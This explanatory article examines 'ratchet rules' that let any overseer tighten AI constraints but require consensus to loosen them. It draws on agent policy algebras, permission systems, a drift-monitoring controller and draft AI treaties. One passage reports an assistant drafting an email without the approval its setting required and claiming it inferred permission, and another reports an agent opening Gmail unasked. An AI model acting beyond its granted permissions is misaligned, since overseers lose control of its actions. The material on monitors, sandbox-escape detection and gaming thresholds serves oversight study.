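# Rules that let any party tighten AI constraints but require consensus to loosen them

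## What does it mean to make tightening easy and loosening hard?

In AI governance, a ratchet rule lets any one of several overseers add a constraint to an AI system but requires all of them to agree before it is removed. A constraint is a limit on what the system may do, or on how its developer may train or deploy it. The name comes from a toothed wheel that can turn only one way. Rules that work at least partly this way appear in software that controls AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as buying goods or sending emails, as well as producing text) and in proposals for international agreements on AI. The usual argument for them is that people can lift a needless restriction later but cannot always undo the damage from a missing one. Critics usually object that a restriction may outlast its reason when any one party can add it or block its removal.

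Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company. Three parties oversee it: the developer that built and runs it, a government evaluator that tests it, and an outside auditor that inspects its records. The one constraint they have agreed on is that the agent must get a human's approval before it spends more than $1,000. Limits like this are common. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud-computing business, shows developers how to set up a policy that lets an agent issue refunds below $1,000, then has them confirm that the software blocks a $2,000 refund.

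Under the ratchet rule, the developer can cut the threshold to $500 without asking anyone. The evaluator can require approval for every purchase from a new supplier, and the auditor can bar the agent from buying gift cards at all. But raising the threshold to $1,001 requires the consent of all three, even though the developer owns the agent.

### Tighter, looser and neither

We can describe a constraint by the set of actions it permits. Paying $1,500 with approval and paying it without approval count as different actions, and the $1,000 constraint permits only the first. When several constraints apply, the agent may do only what all of them permit, so its permitted set is the overlap of their sets. *P* is the permitted set before a change, and *P′* is the permitted set after it.

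- Tightening means that *P′* is a proper subset of *P*: some actions drop out and none come in.
- Loosening means that *P′* is a proper superset of *P*: some actions come in and none drop out.

Lowering the approval threshold from $1,000 to $500 is a tightening, because the AI can no longer make purchases between those amounts without approval and isn't allowed to do anything new. Raising the threshold to $2,000 instead would be a loosening.

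It can be hard to tell from a change's wording whether it tightens or loosens a rule. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a tool that compares two versions of an access policy across every possible request. In its example, a photo-sharing application's policy lets users view photos they own and public image files. A developer splits the policy into three shorter rules to make it easier to read, one of which blocks access to private files. The two versions look equivalent, but the tool classes the new one as less permissive because owners can no longer open their own private photos. Moving one condition fixes the problem. Under a ratchet rule, one party could have made this mistake alone but would have needed everyone's consent to fix it.

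The same tool classifies two policies as "incomparable" when each permits something the other forbids. Suppose the developer offers to replace the $1,000 limit with a monitoring duty, so that the agent may spend any amount without asking, provided it reports each purchase to the auditor within a minute. The new rule would allow an unapproved purchase of $5,000 if the agent reports it, but would forbid an unreported purchase of $50, which was fine before, so neither rule's set of permitted actions contains the other's.

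*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same point through a formal ordering. It describes a policy by seven components: its security profile, the tools the agent may use, the data and memory it may reach, its budget, its duty to produce a usable output, whether it needs human approval, and what evidence it must record. One policy counts as at least as restrictive as another only if it is no looser on any of the seven. The monitoring swap loosens the policy on approval, which the agent no longer needs, and tightens it on evidence, because the agent must keep more records. The ordering therefore doesn't rank the old and new policies against each other.

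Rewording a rule can have this effect even when no one intends a trade. A paper that Lee and Zdancewic co-wrote warns that small changes to a policy's language can make two similar policies incomparable. If the evaluator changes "spends more than $1,000" to "signs a contract worth more than $1,000", the limit no longer covers a single card payment of $1,500, but it does cover a one-year contract at $100 a month.

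So a ratchet rule needs someone to decide which procedure a mixed change must follow. The decision matters because a tightening needs one signature and a loosening needs three. The cautious convention treats a change as a loosening if it permits even one action that was forbidden before. This is easy to apply, but it lets any party block a swap that would make the agent safer overall. Switching to the monitoring duty might well do that if the human approvers barely read what they approve. The developer could add the reporting duty alone and then ask for consent to drop the limit, but the agent would be subject to both until the consent came.

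Scoring each policy by how much it permits would make it possible to rank any two policies, and the quantitative framework that Prince and Bultan helped to develop compares policies along these lines. But permissiveness is a poor measure of danger. A simple count would treat a change as tightening if it allowed one ruinous transfer and blocked a thousand trivial ones. The remaining option is to let a person or body judge whether the change lowers risk overall, but that judge would then hold much of the power that the ratchet rule was meant to spread among the three parties.

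### The ratchet rule and the intersection rule

The ratchet rule is easy to confuse with the milder intersection rule, under which the agent may take an action only while every party allows it. (Tripathi and colleagues, for instance, combine policies by intersection.) Both rules let a single party stop an action. If that party later changes its mind, it can lift its own restriction alone under the intersection rule, but it needs the other parties' consent under the ratchet rule.

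Suppose that in March the auditor finds that the agent has been paying some invoices twice, and lowers the approval threshold to $200. The developer and the evaluator were content with $1,000. By June the developer has fixed the fault, and the auditor has checked the fix and wants to restore the $1,000 threshold. Under the intersection rule, the auditor withdraws its restriction and the threshold returns to $1,000 the same day. Under the ratchet rule, the auditor needs the consent of the developer and the evaluator, neither of which asked for the $200 limit. The developer will presumably agree. The evaluator may have doubts about the fix, or may have no staff free to review the request until autumn.

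For a single threshold the difference comes down to two short formulas. Let *ℓᵢ(t)* be the threshold that party *i* sets at time *t*. Then the threshold in force is:

- under the intersection rule, the minimum of *ℓᵢ(t)* over all parties, which is the lowest figure that any party sets now;
- under the ratchet rule, the minimum of *ℓᵢ(s)* over all parties and all times *s* up to *t*, counting from the last figure on which everyone agreed.

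The ratchet formula is a running minimum, and a known weakness of running minimums is that one faulty reading can lower them permanently. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a proposal for keeping certified robots within their authorised limits after deployment, considered tying a robot's authority to the worst score it had ever received, but rejected the plain version for this reason. If faulty readings occur at any rate above zero, the chance of at least one approaches certainty over time, and without a way to reset the minimum, the robot's authority shrinks toward nothing. The proposal has not been tested empirically, but this argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on such tests.

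The same arithmetic applies to the purchasing agent. If each of the three parties independently had, for illustration, a 2% chance each month of adding a restriction by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 52% over a year and 97% over five years. Under the intersection rule, the party that erred can remove its restriction once it notices the mistake, but under the ratchet rule the restriction stays until every party agrees to remove it.

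Eide and Holt still keep an asymmetry. In their scheme, confirmed evidence of drift automatically reduces the robot's authority, while any expansion must wait for human review. They reason that harm from too much authority may be irreversible, whereas delaying an expansion only loses time. This makes loosening harder than tightening without giving any party a permanent veto.

The two rules also differ less than they appear to in the June episode. If the evaluator wants a $200 limit, the intersection rule lets it impose one in its own name on the day the auditor drops out. When every party is alert and acts on what it wants, both rules produce the same threshold. They differ when a party is silent, absent or undecided. Under the intersection rule, a restriction lapses if no party will sponsor it. The ratchet rule keeps the restriction until every party acts to end it, so the evaluator can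 keep the $200 limit in place without ever claiming that the agent needs it.

### Other ways to divide the power

Several other rules are possible for the same three parties.

| Rule | Who can tighten | Who can loosen | What happens to the auditor's $200 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet rule | Any one party | All three together | Starts at once; ends when all three consent |
| Intersection rule | Any one party | The party that set the restriction | Starts at once; ends when the auditor withdraws it |
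| Majority both ways | Any two | Any two | Needs one ally to start; any two can end it |
| Consensus both ways | All three together | All three together | Needs all three to start and all three to end |
| One party both ways | Any one party | Any one party | Starts at once; the developer can lift it an hour later |
| Reverse ratchet | Nobody | Whoever the design names | Never starts |

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, weigh several of these for a scheme in which states would agree on rules built into AI chips. Requiring consensus both to tighten and to loosen makes loosening exactly as hard as the ratchet rule does, but Aarne and Petrie observe that it lets the most risk-tolerant party set the overall tolerance for risk, because that party can refuse every new restriction. In the example, the developer could keep the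 threshold at $1,000 no matter how many double payments the auditor found. Under the ratchet rule, the least risk-tolerant party sets the overall tolerance for risk.

Majority voting avoids both extremes but lets two parties combine against the third. Aarne and Petrie worry that a bloc of states could write rules to throttle a rival's chips, although they accept that some states might want a supermajority to have power over any one of them. If any one party can tighten or loosen the rules alone, the rules barely constrain anyone, because whoever acted last gets its way. The reverse ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, seems perverse for a purchasing agent. Aarne and Petrie find it plausible mainly where the starting rules are very strict, for instance after a major incident.

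### Two errors and one bias

Any of these rules can leave a constraint in force when the system would be safe without it, which is over-restriction, or leave a constraint out when the system is dangerous without it, which is under-restriction. Keeping the threshold at $1,000 while the agent pays forged invoices of $900 is under-restriction. Keeping the $200 limit after the developer has fixed the fault, so that forty routine orders a day still go to a human, is over-restriction. Both definitions depend on the facts about the agent, not on what the parties believed, so careful people can make either error.

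Excessive restriction wastes time and may also reduce safety. In a security blog post, AWS argues that relying on human approval as the main control can lead to approval fatigue. AWS has an interest in making this argument because it sells an alternative, but the effect is plausible. A reviewer who has approved forty harmless orders will probably check the next one less carefully.

The ratchet rule combines two separate choices that affect different errors. Making tightening easy reduces under-restriction, because one alert party is enough to add a limit. Requiring consensus to loosen makes over-restriction last longer, but it guards against parties that would lift a limit too soon. A designer can make tightening easy without giving every party a veto over withdrawing a limit, as the intersection rule does.

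People who defend an old constraint often face the charge of status-quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Favouring the existing constraint is therefore a bias only if the evidence doesn't justify it. In the classic experiments, reported in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave students hypothetical choices, such as how to invest an inheritance among four options. Some students were told that they had inherited cash, and others that the money was already in one of the four investments. More students chose an option when it was the existing arrangement. The researchers extrapolated that two options that would split people evenly on neutral terms would split them 59 to 41 if one were the status quo. A later replication, *Revisiting status quo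 bias*, ran two online experiments with 311 and 316 participants and found strong support for the effect in three of four scenarios. These studies tested individuals making hypothetical choices, so they give reason to suspect the bias among an AI agent's overseers but don't show how large it would be.

A constraint's long life does not prove the charge, because the constraint may still be right. Five years without a serious loss does little to settle that, since we would expect the same record whether the $1,000 limit was working or useless. A constraint may also last because changing it is burdensome: Bostrom and Ord mention transaction costs and the effort of thinking as innocent explanations that experimenters had to rule out before they could speak of bias. The ratchet rule itself can also keep the limit in place. Two parties may want the limit gone while the third refuses, or all three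 may want a change but disagree about which one. The limit then survives although most or all of them would prefer something else.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is to ask someone who thinks raising a quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Someone who rejects both changes needs a reason to believe the present value is about the best one, though people can often give such a reason, according to the passage quoted in LessWrong's entry on the *reversal test*. If the evaluator refuses to raise the $1,000 threshold to $2,000, it seems to think $1,000 is better than the figures on either side, because the ratchet rule let it cut the threshold to $500 at any time and it hasn't. It may have a good reason, such as that the company's insurance covers unapproved losses only up to $1,000. If its only reason is that the figure has always been $1,000, the suspicion of bias is fair.

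## How does AI software let anyone add a restriction?

Software can let any party restrict an AI agent by giving each party its own policy and applying the intersection rule. Tripathi and colleagues, of Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania, wrote out the mathematics of this approach and tested an implementation.

### Combining three policies

Their policy algebra has a rule for combining each of the seven components listed earlier: profile (*p*), tools (*T*), data and memory (*Θ*), budget (*B*), output duty (*Q*), human approval (*h*) and evidence (*E*). Two policies combine into:

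(*p₁* ⊔ *p₂*, *T₁* ∩ *T₂*, *Θ₁* ∩ *Θ₂*, min(*B₁*, *B₂*), *Q₁* ⊔ *Q₂*, *h₁* ∨ *h₂*, *E₁* ∪ *E₂*)

The symbol ⊔ picks the stricter of two settings, and ∩ keeps only what both policies allow. The agent gets the smaller budget, needs approval if either policy requires it, and must record everything either policy requires. The four profiles are Low, Medium, High and Very High. A higher profile adds more checks, such as step-by-step logs, but doesn't unlock any tools or data.

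Here is how three policies might combine for the purchasing agent. The budget covers the agent's own running costs, such as calls to a language model.

| Component | Developer | Evaluator | Auditor | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Medium | High | Low | High |
| Tools | Search, order, email | Search, order, email | Search, order | Search, order |
| Data | Supplier and stock records | Supplier records | Supplier and payment records | Supplier records |
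| Budget per run | $40 | $25 | $60 | $25 |
| Output duty | None | Save a draft order before half the budget is gone | None | Save a draft order before half the budget is gone |
| Human approval | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence | Order number | Supplier's name | Approver's name | All three |

Combining the developer's policy with the evaluator's gives a High profile, all three tools and a $25 budget, with no approval required. Adding the auditor's policy removes email and requires human approval. The policies can be combined in any order, and adding the same one twice changes nothing. Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as strict as each original policy. They also prove that it is no stricter than necessary, because any other policy that satisfied all three parties would be at least as strict.

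An agent restricted this way may not be useful. If the evaluator removed the ordering tool, the purchasing agent could only search, even though the developer and the auditor both want it to place orders.

The same operation applies when the agent delegates work to another agent. A sub-agent with a Low profile and an email tool would have to work under the High profile and without email, so the purchasing agent can't escape its limits by delegating. Budgets need an extra rule. If the agent has $25 left and starts three sub-agents, taking the smaller budget for each would let them spend $25 each, or $75 in all. The algebra therefore also requires the shares of the agent and its sub-agents to add up to no more than the remaining budget.

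Under the intersection rule, the auditor can later act alone to restore email or drop the approval requirement, but only if the platform keeps the three original policies. The combined policy doesn't record who removed email, and its $25 budget doesn't show whether the developer had asked for $40 or $400. If a platform stored only the combined policy and combined every later change with it, the budget could fall but never rise. Storing policies this way could turn an intersection rule into something close to a ratchet rule without anyone choosing one.

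### What the tests measured

Tripathi and colleagues ran their software on 612 records of multi-step tasks, called traces. The traces contained 1,936 events, of which 842 broke at least one policy condition and 1,094 should have gone ahead. For comparison, they ran the same traces through a simpler gate that checked the user's role and a list of approved tools.

| Measure | Roles and tool list | Policy algebra |
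|---|---|---|
| Violating events that met an intervention | 565 of 842 (67.1%) | 798 of 842 (94.8%) |
| Permissible events wrongly held up | 23 of 1,094 (2.1%) | 46 of 1,094 (4.2%) |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

Of the 798 interventions, 619 denied the action outright, 121 asked a human for approval, and 58 made the agent save usable work before its budget ran out. The outright denials covered about 74% of the violating events. The approval requests prevent harm only if the human who receives them is paying attention.

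The software let 44 violating events through. It did worst on attempts to escape a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) or reach a forbidden network, catching 34 of 43. Tripathi and colleagues trace the misses to wrong or incomplete information, such as mislabelled documents and poor descriptions of tools. Software that combines policies correctly can still release payroll records if they are labelled as public.

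The results are better evidence of whether the software follows its policies than of whether the agent is safe. The researchers built the test set themselves and defined an unsafe event as one that breaks a policy condition, so a harmful action that broke no condition would have counted as safe. The comparison gate was also a weak baseline. It didn't check budgets, data classes, or what happened to a policy when one agent delegated to another, although the test set included cases of each. It let a delegated task run under a weaker profile in 31 of 188 cases. The policy algebra did so in none of them, as we'd expect from a rule that always picks the stricter profile. The tests also don't show how much of the improvement came from letting any layer tighten the constraints and how much came from checking more things. The paper reports no repeated runs or uncertainty intervals, and calls for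 larger, independently built test sets.

One part of the design does resemble a ratchet. After each round of tests, a repair step adds new or stricter rules to the policy set:

*Π*ₜ₊₁ = *Π*ₜ ∪ Repair(*F*ₜ)

Here *Π*ₜ is the current set of rules and *F*ₜ is the set of failed cases. The paper lists six kinds of failure, including an unsafe tool call that got through and a missing audit record, and every remedy adds or tightens a rule. It describes no step for loosening rules in response to the 46 permissible events that the software wrongly held up. The repair loop therefore only adds restrictions, though someone could still edit the policies by hand.

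### Deny rules and tokens

Letting the strictest rule win is a much older idea than AI agents. XACML, a standard language for writing access rules, has a setting called "deny overrides", under which one rule that denies a request overrides any number of rules that permit it. If ten rules let the purchasing agent read a folder and an eleventh forbids it, the agent can't read the folder. Cedar, the language behind the AWS policies described earlier, works this way by default.

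"Deny overrides" settles conflicts between existing rules but doesn't determine who may delete one. If one administrator maintains the list, they can delete the eleventh rule and restore access at once. XACML also offers the opposite setting, "permit overrides", so an administrator can choose whether denials take priority.

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, put the restriction inside the credential instead. A macaroon is a digital token that grants access to a service, and anyone who holds one can add a condition to it without contacting the service. Its security comes from a keyed hash, a function *H* that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can easily compute the code, but working back from the code to the key is infeasible.

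Suppose the company's payment server holds a secret key *K* and issues the purchasing agent a token with the identifier *id*. Each new condition *c* goes through the hash, with the previous code as the key:

- *s₀* = *H*(*K*, *id*)
- *s₁* = *H*(*s₀*, *c₁*), where *c₁* is "payments under $1,000 only"
- *s₂* = *H*(*s₁*, *c₂*), where *c₂* is "payments to the courier only"

The server adds the first condition and gives the agent a token containing *id*, *c₁* and *s₁*. To have a sub-agent book a delivery, the agent adds the second condition and passes on *id*, *c₁*, *c₂* and *s₂*. The sub-agent could add a third condition in the same way. To remove the second, it would need *s₁*, which it never received and can't compute from *s₂*. When the sub-agent tries to pay, the server starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and checks every condition.

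A macaroon prevents a recipient from loosening a restriction alone, but loosening it doesn't require everyone's consent. The sub-agent can't remove the courier condition by itself, but the purchasing agent could give it the original token, which lacks the condition, or the server could issue a new token without it at any time. The condition also doesn't bind the purchasing agent, which can keep paying other suppliers with the original token.

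### How long restrictions last in practice

Companies that train AI models also treat requests to loosen a model's limits differently from requests for more caution. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, tells Claude to scrutinise requests to unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, ranks instructions by source, so a user can't lift a limit that OpenAI or a developer has placed beyond users' control.

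A model often can't verify who wrote a message, which is a practical reason to treat requests to tighten a constraint differently from requests to loosen one. Suppose the purchasing agent receives an unsigned note, apparently from the auditor, that cuts its approval threshold to $500. Obeying the note wastes some time if it is fake, but obeying a fake note that raises the threshold to $50,000 could cost the company a lot of money.

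These instructions don't create a ratchet rule. A user who asks a chatbot to avoid medical advice can usually withdraw the request a minute later, and the request doesn't normally carry over to the next conversation unless the product stores it. The documents cover how readily a model should accept a change, but not who must consent before a restriction ends.

Agent products add permission settings outside the model. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five products in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). They used the interfaces as ordinary users would, so their findings describe visible behaviour at that time, not the companies' internal rules.

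Claude let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". A user who blocked a tool could later unblock it. "Needs approval" did not always make Claude ask first. In one test, it created an email draft without asking, and when the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The researchers found no way to turn off this automatic approval except by blocking the tool. Codex had a similar automatic reviewer, but it was off by default, and users who turned it on could turn it off at any time.

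ChatGPT's chat mode, by contrast, asked for approval of every action that its permissions covered. It also refused to send an email that the researchers had worded like a common attack, even though they, as the users, had asked it to. In agent mode, however, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser, and ChatGPT opened Gmail there without asking.

The researchers found no way to revoke Claude Cowork's access to a folder within the app once a user had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but reopening an old session restored it. Within a session, users could therefore loosen a limit but not tighten it again, which is the reverse of a ratchet rule.

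The research prototypes gave users even less ability to change permissions later. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, two of them only between sessions. Two other systems learned from users' decisions to allow or deny actions but gave users no way to undo what the software had learned. If a user denied a harmless action or granted a permission by mistake, the effect could last.

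Restrictions may also erode without any formal decision to lift them. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) describe this happening in financial services. Firms introduce an agent to support human decisions, then gradually relax its confirmation requirements until it has the powers of a high-risk system but is still overseen like a cautious pilot project. A rule that makes tightening easy would do little to prevent this unless it also required approval for each small loosening.

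The closest thing to a ratchet in these designs is an automatic controller proposed by Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*. Their software, RiskGate, watches how an agent behaves and compares the results with a set of thresholds. One threshold limits how far the agent's recent pattern of actions may drift from its normal pattern. When the agent comes close to a limit, the controller may leave the thresholds alone, tighten them or stop the agent altogether. If *u* is the current set of thresholds, where a lower number is stricter, the controller may choose only from:

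{*u′* : *u′* ≤ *u*} ∪ {STOP}

Marín and Chaudhary rule out automatic loosening because an attacker might be able to trigger it. RiskGate measures the agent's safety margin as (*τ* − *d*)/*τ*, where *d* is the measured drift and *τ* is the threshold. With a drift of 0.08 and a threshold of 0.085, the margin is about 6%. Raising the threshold to 0.16 would lift the margin to 50% without changing the agent's behaviour. An attacker who could provoke the software into raising its threshold would therefore also make the agent look safer.

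Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the controller can't loosen a threshold it has made too strict. A human operator has to reset it, although a separate learning component can also adjust thresholds slowly as evidence comes in. One operator can do the reset alone, so the design is not a full ratchet rule among several parties. The paper works through two attack scenarios with assumed numbers and leaves testing to later work.

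### Label creep and authorised release

Restrictions on data can build up even when nobody adds a new one. Many secure systems attach a label to each piece of data, such as "public" or "private", and pass the label on to anything made from it. Several of the agent systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed use this method, called information flow control. Private data may go only to tools cleared to receive it, and a document that mixes public and private sources counts as private.

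Suppose the purchasing agent reads 49 public price lists and one confidential contract, then writes a one-page summary. The summary becomes confidential, even if nothing in it came from the contract. A report that draws on the summary becomes confidential too, and so does an email that quotes the report. Security researchers call this label creep. If 5% of documents are confidential and the agent picks its sources at random, a summary of ten documents has about a 40% chance of becoming confidential, and a summary of fifty has about a 92% chance. Eventually the agent may be unable to send a supplier an ordinary delivery date.

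Each step follows the rules, and the software can't easily tell whether a fact from the contract has shaped the summary, so dropping the label automatically would risk a leak. The usual remedy is declassification, in which someone with the right authority decides that specific data may go to more people.

When several parties have an interest in the same data, the system also has to determine whose authority counts. In the decentralized label model, which Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov introduced in 1997, each owner attaches its own list of permitted readers, and a person may read the data only if every owner's list includes them. Suppose a report combines the auditor's payment records with the evaluator's test results:

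- The auditor's list: auditor, evaluator, developer
- The evaluator's list: evaluator, auditor

The developer can't read the report because the evaluator's list leaves the developer out. Only the evaluator can change this, by adding the developer to its own list, and it doesn't need the auditor's agreement. If the auditor had also left the developer out, both would have to relax their lists first. Adding an owner's policy or removing a reader doesn't require an owner's authority, because neither lets anyone new see the data. This is the intersection rule applied to information, and it fixes label creep only when the owners are available and willing to relax their lists.

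Joshi and colleagues allow a narrower exception to a general ban. In one of their examples, an organisation forbids its agents to export any regulated dataset. Under deny overrides, that ban would defeat every permission. Their system, AgenticRei, lets the policy's author rank a particular permission above the ban. An agent may then export the data, but only if it presents a credential from the compliance authority named in the policy. The system can also waive duties, such as a requirement to notify the head of security after installing software.

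Authorised release has drawbacks. PRUDENTIA, one of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, labels data and asks the user on every query whether to override its default policies. This keeps a person in charge of each exception, but Michael and Roesner consider it a heavy burden on users. They cite earlier research showing that people allow too much when prompts overwhelm them. A compliance office that issues one credential for a whole class of exports would face fewer decisions, but each mistake could release more data. The credential also has to be hard to forge. AgenticRei's prototype only simulates that check by comparing the issuer's name with the policy, and doesn't yet verify a cryptographic signature.

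## Who can tighten and who can loosen under existing AI policies and proposals?

Few AI policies or proposals use a full ratchet rule. Only one of the eleven arrangements in the table below does, and it is an optional setting in a proposed design for AI chips. Several others let one official, company or government department restrict AI quickly, but either the restriction lapses unless a larger group confirms it, or whoever imposed it can lift it alone.

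Two of the proposals are draft treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at all kinds of thinking. One, the website draft, is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book. The other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The chip design is the one Aarne and Petrie analyse.

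| Arrangement | Who can tighten | Who can loosen | Does it expire? | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website draft: training limits | Director-General at once; Council majority for good | Council majority; two thirds for an exemption | Emergency changes lapse after 30 days | Majority both ways, plus a hold |
| Website draft: the treaty's articles | All member states | All member states | No | Consensus both ways |
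| US–China draft: training limits | Director-General at once; both countries for good | Technical body, if neither country vetoes | Emergency changes lapse after 30 days | Consensus both ways, plus a hold |
| US–China draft: a single training run | Either country's inspector | The inspector who objected | Covers one run | Intersection rule |
| Superintelligence statement | Not specified | Nobody named; needs scientific consensus and public support | No | No voting rule |
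| Chip rules that a majority can extend | All approvers | All approvers | Yes, unless a majority extends them | Consensus both ways |
| Chip rules that nobody can extend | Any one approver, by refusing to renew | All approvers | The rules do, but the lockdown that follows doesn't | Ratchet rule |
| Chip rules without forced updates | Nobody | All approvers, with the chip owner | No | Reverse ratchet |
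| Anthropic's safety policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | No | One party both ways |
| US controls on Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | The department ended them after 18 days | Intersection rule |
| EU list of high-risk AI uses | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | The same bodies, on different conditions | No | Same procedure both ways |

### The website draft

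Both treaties limit the size of training runs, the computations that produce an AI model. They ban runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and require monitoring of those above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. The 10²⁴ limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so both treaties would, from the start, forbid runs as large as some that companies have already completed.

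Under the website draft, an international agency would enforce these limits. A Director-General would run its technical staff, and an Executive Council of 15 states would oversee them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the other ten members would serve two-year terms.

Suppose the Director-General learns of a new training method that makes runs of 5 × 10²³ operations dangerous. The If Anyone Builds It draft allows immediate changes where waiting would create a security risk, so the Director-General can cut the limit to 10²³ operations that day. The cut lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If Council members can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep the lower limit.

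This is a hold, so if the Council can't meet or decide, the limit returns to 10²⁴ on 31 March. Under a ratchet rule, it would stay at 10²³ until everyone agreed to raise it.

The emergency power covers any time-sensitive change to the limits, including loosening them. The wording would let a Director-General raise a limit, perhaps so that a government could train a model to defend against an attack already under way, although the security condition makes this unlikely.

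For ordinary loosening, the draft requires more votes to exempt one activity than to raise the limit for everyone. Exempting an activity, such as training for medical technology, takes two thirds of the Council and the Director-General's judgement that the activity is safe. Raising the limit takes only a majority, provided the technical staff propose it. With all 15 members voting, eight could let every company train at 10²⁵ operations, but ten would have to agree before a single hospital project could exceed the old limit. This looks like an oversight. The drafters warn that they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

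Changing the treaty's articles is much harder. The *Treaty Revision Process* from If Anyone Builds It requires a third of the member states to support considering an amendment, and then every member to accept it. If the treaty had 150 members, 50 could force a debate, but any one could defeat the proposal. Silence counts as acceptance only when the Council recommends an amendment, which then passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days. One state could therefore preserve the ban on superintelligence indefinitely, but it could also block an article that made the treaty stricter.

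Under this arrangement, a majority can adjust the numerical limits, but changing the ban itself requires unanimity. The two kinds of change are hard to tell apart. Raising the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ might pass as a technical adjustment, but raising it to 10³⁰ would leave the ban with little effect. The draft requires a full amendment for "fundamental revisions" to an article's purpose but doesn't specify who decides what is fundamental. A dispute would presumably go to the Council, where the same majority that wanted the change could rule that a majority vote was enough.

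The agency also has powers over individual runs. A state must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it starts, and if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. But the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, and the state's only remedy is to appeal to the Director-General or the Council. The agency can also pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities, and decides when it may resume.

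### The US–China draft

Scher and colleagues keep the 30-day emergency power but replace the 15-member Council with one that starts with only the United States and China. The new Council makes all its decisions by consensus, and each country can veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day.

The two drafts would lead to different outcomes if, after the emergency cut of 1 March, China wanted to keep the lower limit and the United States didn't. Under the US–China draft, the limit would return to 10²⁴ at the end of the month, because keeping the cut requires both countries' approval. Under the website draft, other states could outvote the United States and keep the cut. They could also outvote both countries together, which is one reason to doubt that either would sign.

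Scher and colleagues defend the smaller Council on practical grounds. The two countries lead AI development, so an agreement would probably fail if either rejected it. Rules are also quicker to change when fewer states must consent. Other countries could join the treaty and recommend amendments, but the Council wouldn't have to adopt them, and its decisions would bind those countries too.

They also argue that consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It does, but it protects them equally well from pressure to tighten them. Scher and colleagues point out that training methods improve, so a training run of 10²⁴ operations produces a more capable model each year. A fixed limit therefore permits more capable models over time. The draft restricts research into better methods to slow this, but if that research continues anyway, a deadlock between the two countries favours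 the one that wants looser rules.

Individual training runs above 10²² operations follow a stricter procedure. Inspectors from both countries must be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. This is an intersection rule, since an American inspector who objects on Monday can sign on Tuesday without asking the Chinese inspector to reconsider. The run can't start until both inspectors have signed, whereas the website draft lets a run start if the agency fails to answer in time.

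The draft agreement largely stops a state from getting around a veto on looser rules by withdrawing, as treaty members usually can. It has no end date, though the Council must call a review conference every three years. A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that time it must surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, so that it can't build dangerous systems after leaving.

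Neither treaty is a ratchet rule, because no single party can make a restriction last. The Director-General comes closest, because the article that creates the emergency power in each draft doesn't forbid reissuing a lapsed change. A Director-General might therefore renew a restriction every 30 days. In the website draft, two thirds of the Council could then dismiss the Director-General. In the US–China draft, both countries would have to agree to the dismissal, so a Director-General with one country's support might keep a restriction in place for a long time. Drafters could prevent this by barring a second emergency order on the same evidence.

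### A ban that depends on evidence

A rule can name the evidence that would justify lifting a restriction, instead of requiring a vote. An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, takes this approach. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably", along with strong public buy-in. The signatories include Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

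The statement shares the ratchet rule's asymmetry, since it sets two conditions for ending the ban and none for starting it. But it gives nobody a veto, and it doesn't identify who would decide that the conditions had been met. Suppose a survey found that 80% of AI researchers thought superintelligence could be built safely. Supporters of lifting the ban would call that a broad consensus, but opponents could reply that one expert in five still expected a disaster. A government that adopted the statement would have to choose a threshold, a polling method and a definition of who counts as a scientist.

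Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one possible form of such a prohibition, but its voting rules include neither condition. The United States and China could together raise the limits without consulting scientists or the public. Either country could also keep the limits in place after both conditions had been met, by refusing to raise them.

A voting rule gives a clear answer even when the voters ignore the evidence. Basing the rule on evidence instead ties the restriction to its purpose, but people may then argue over whether the restriction still applies.

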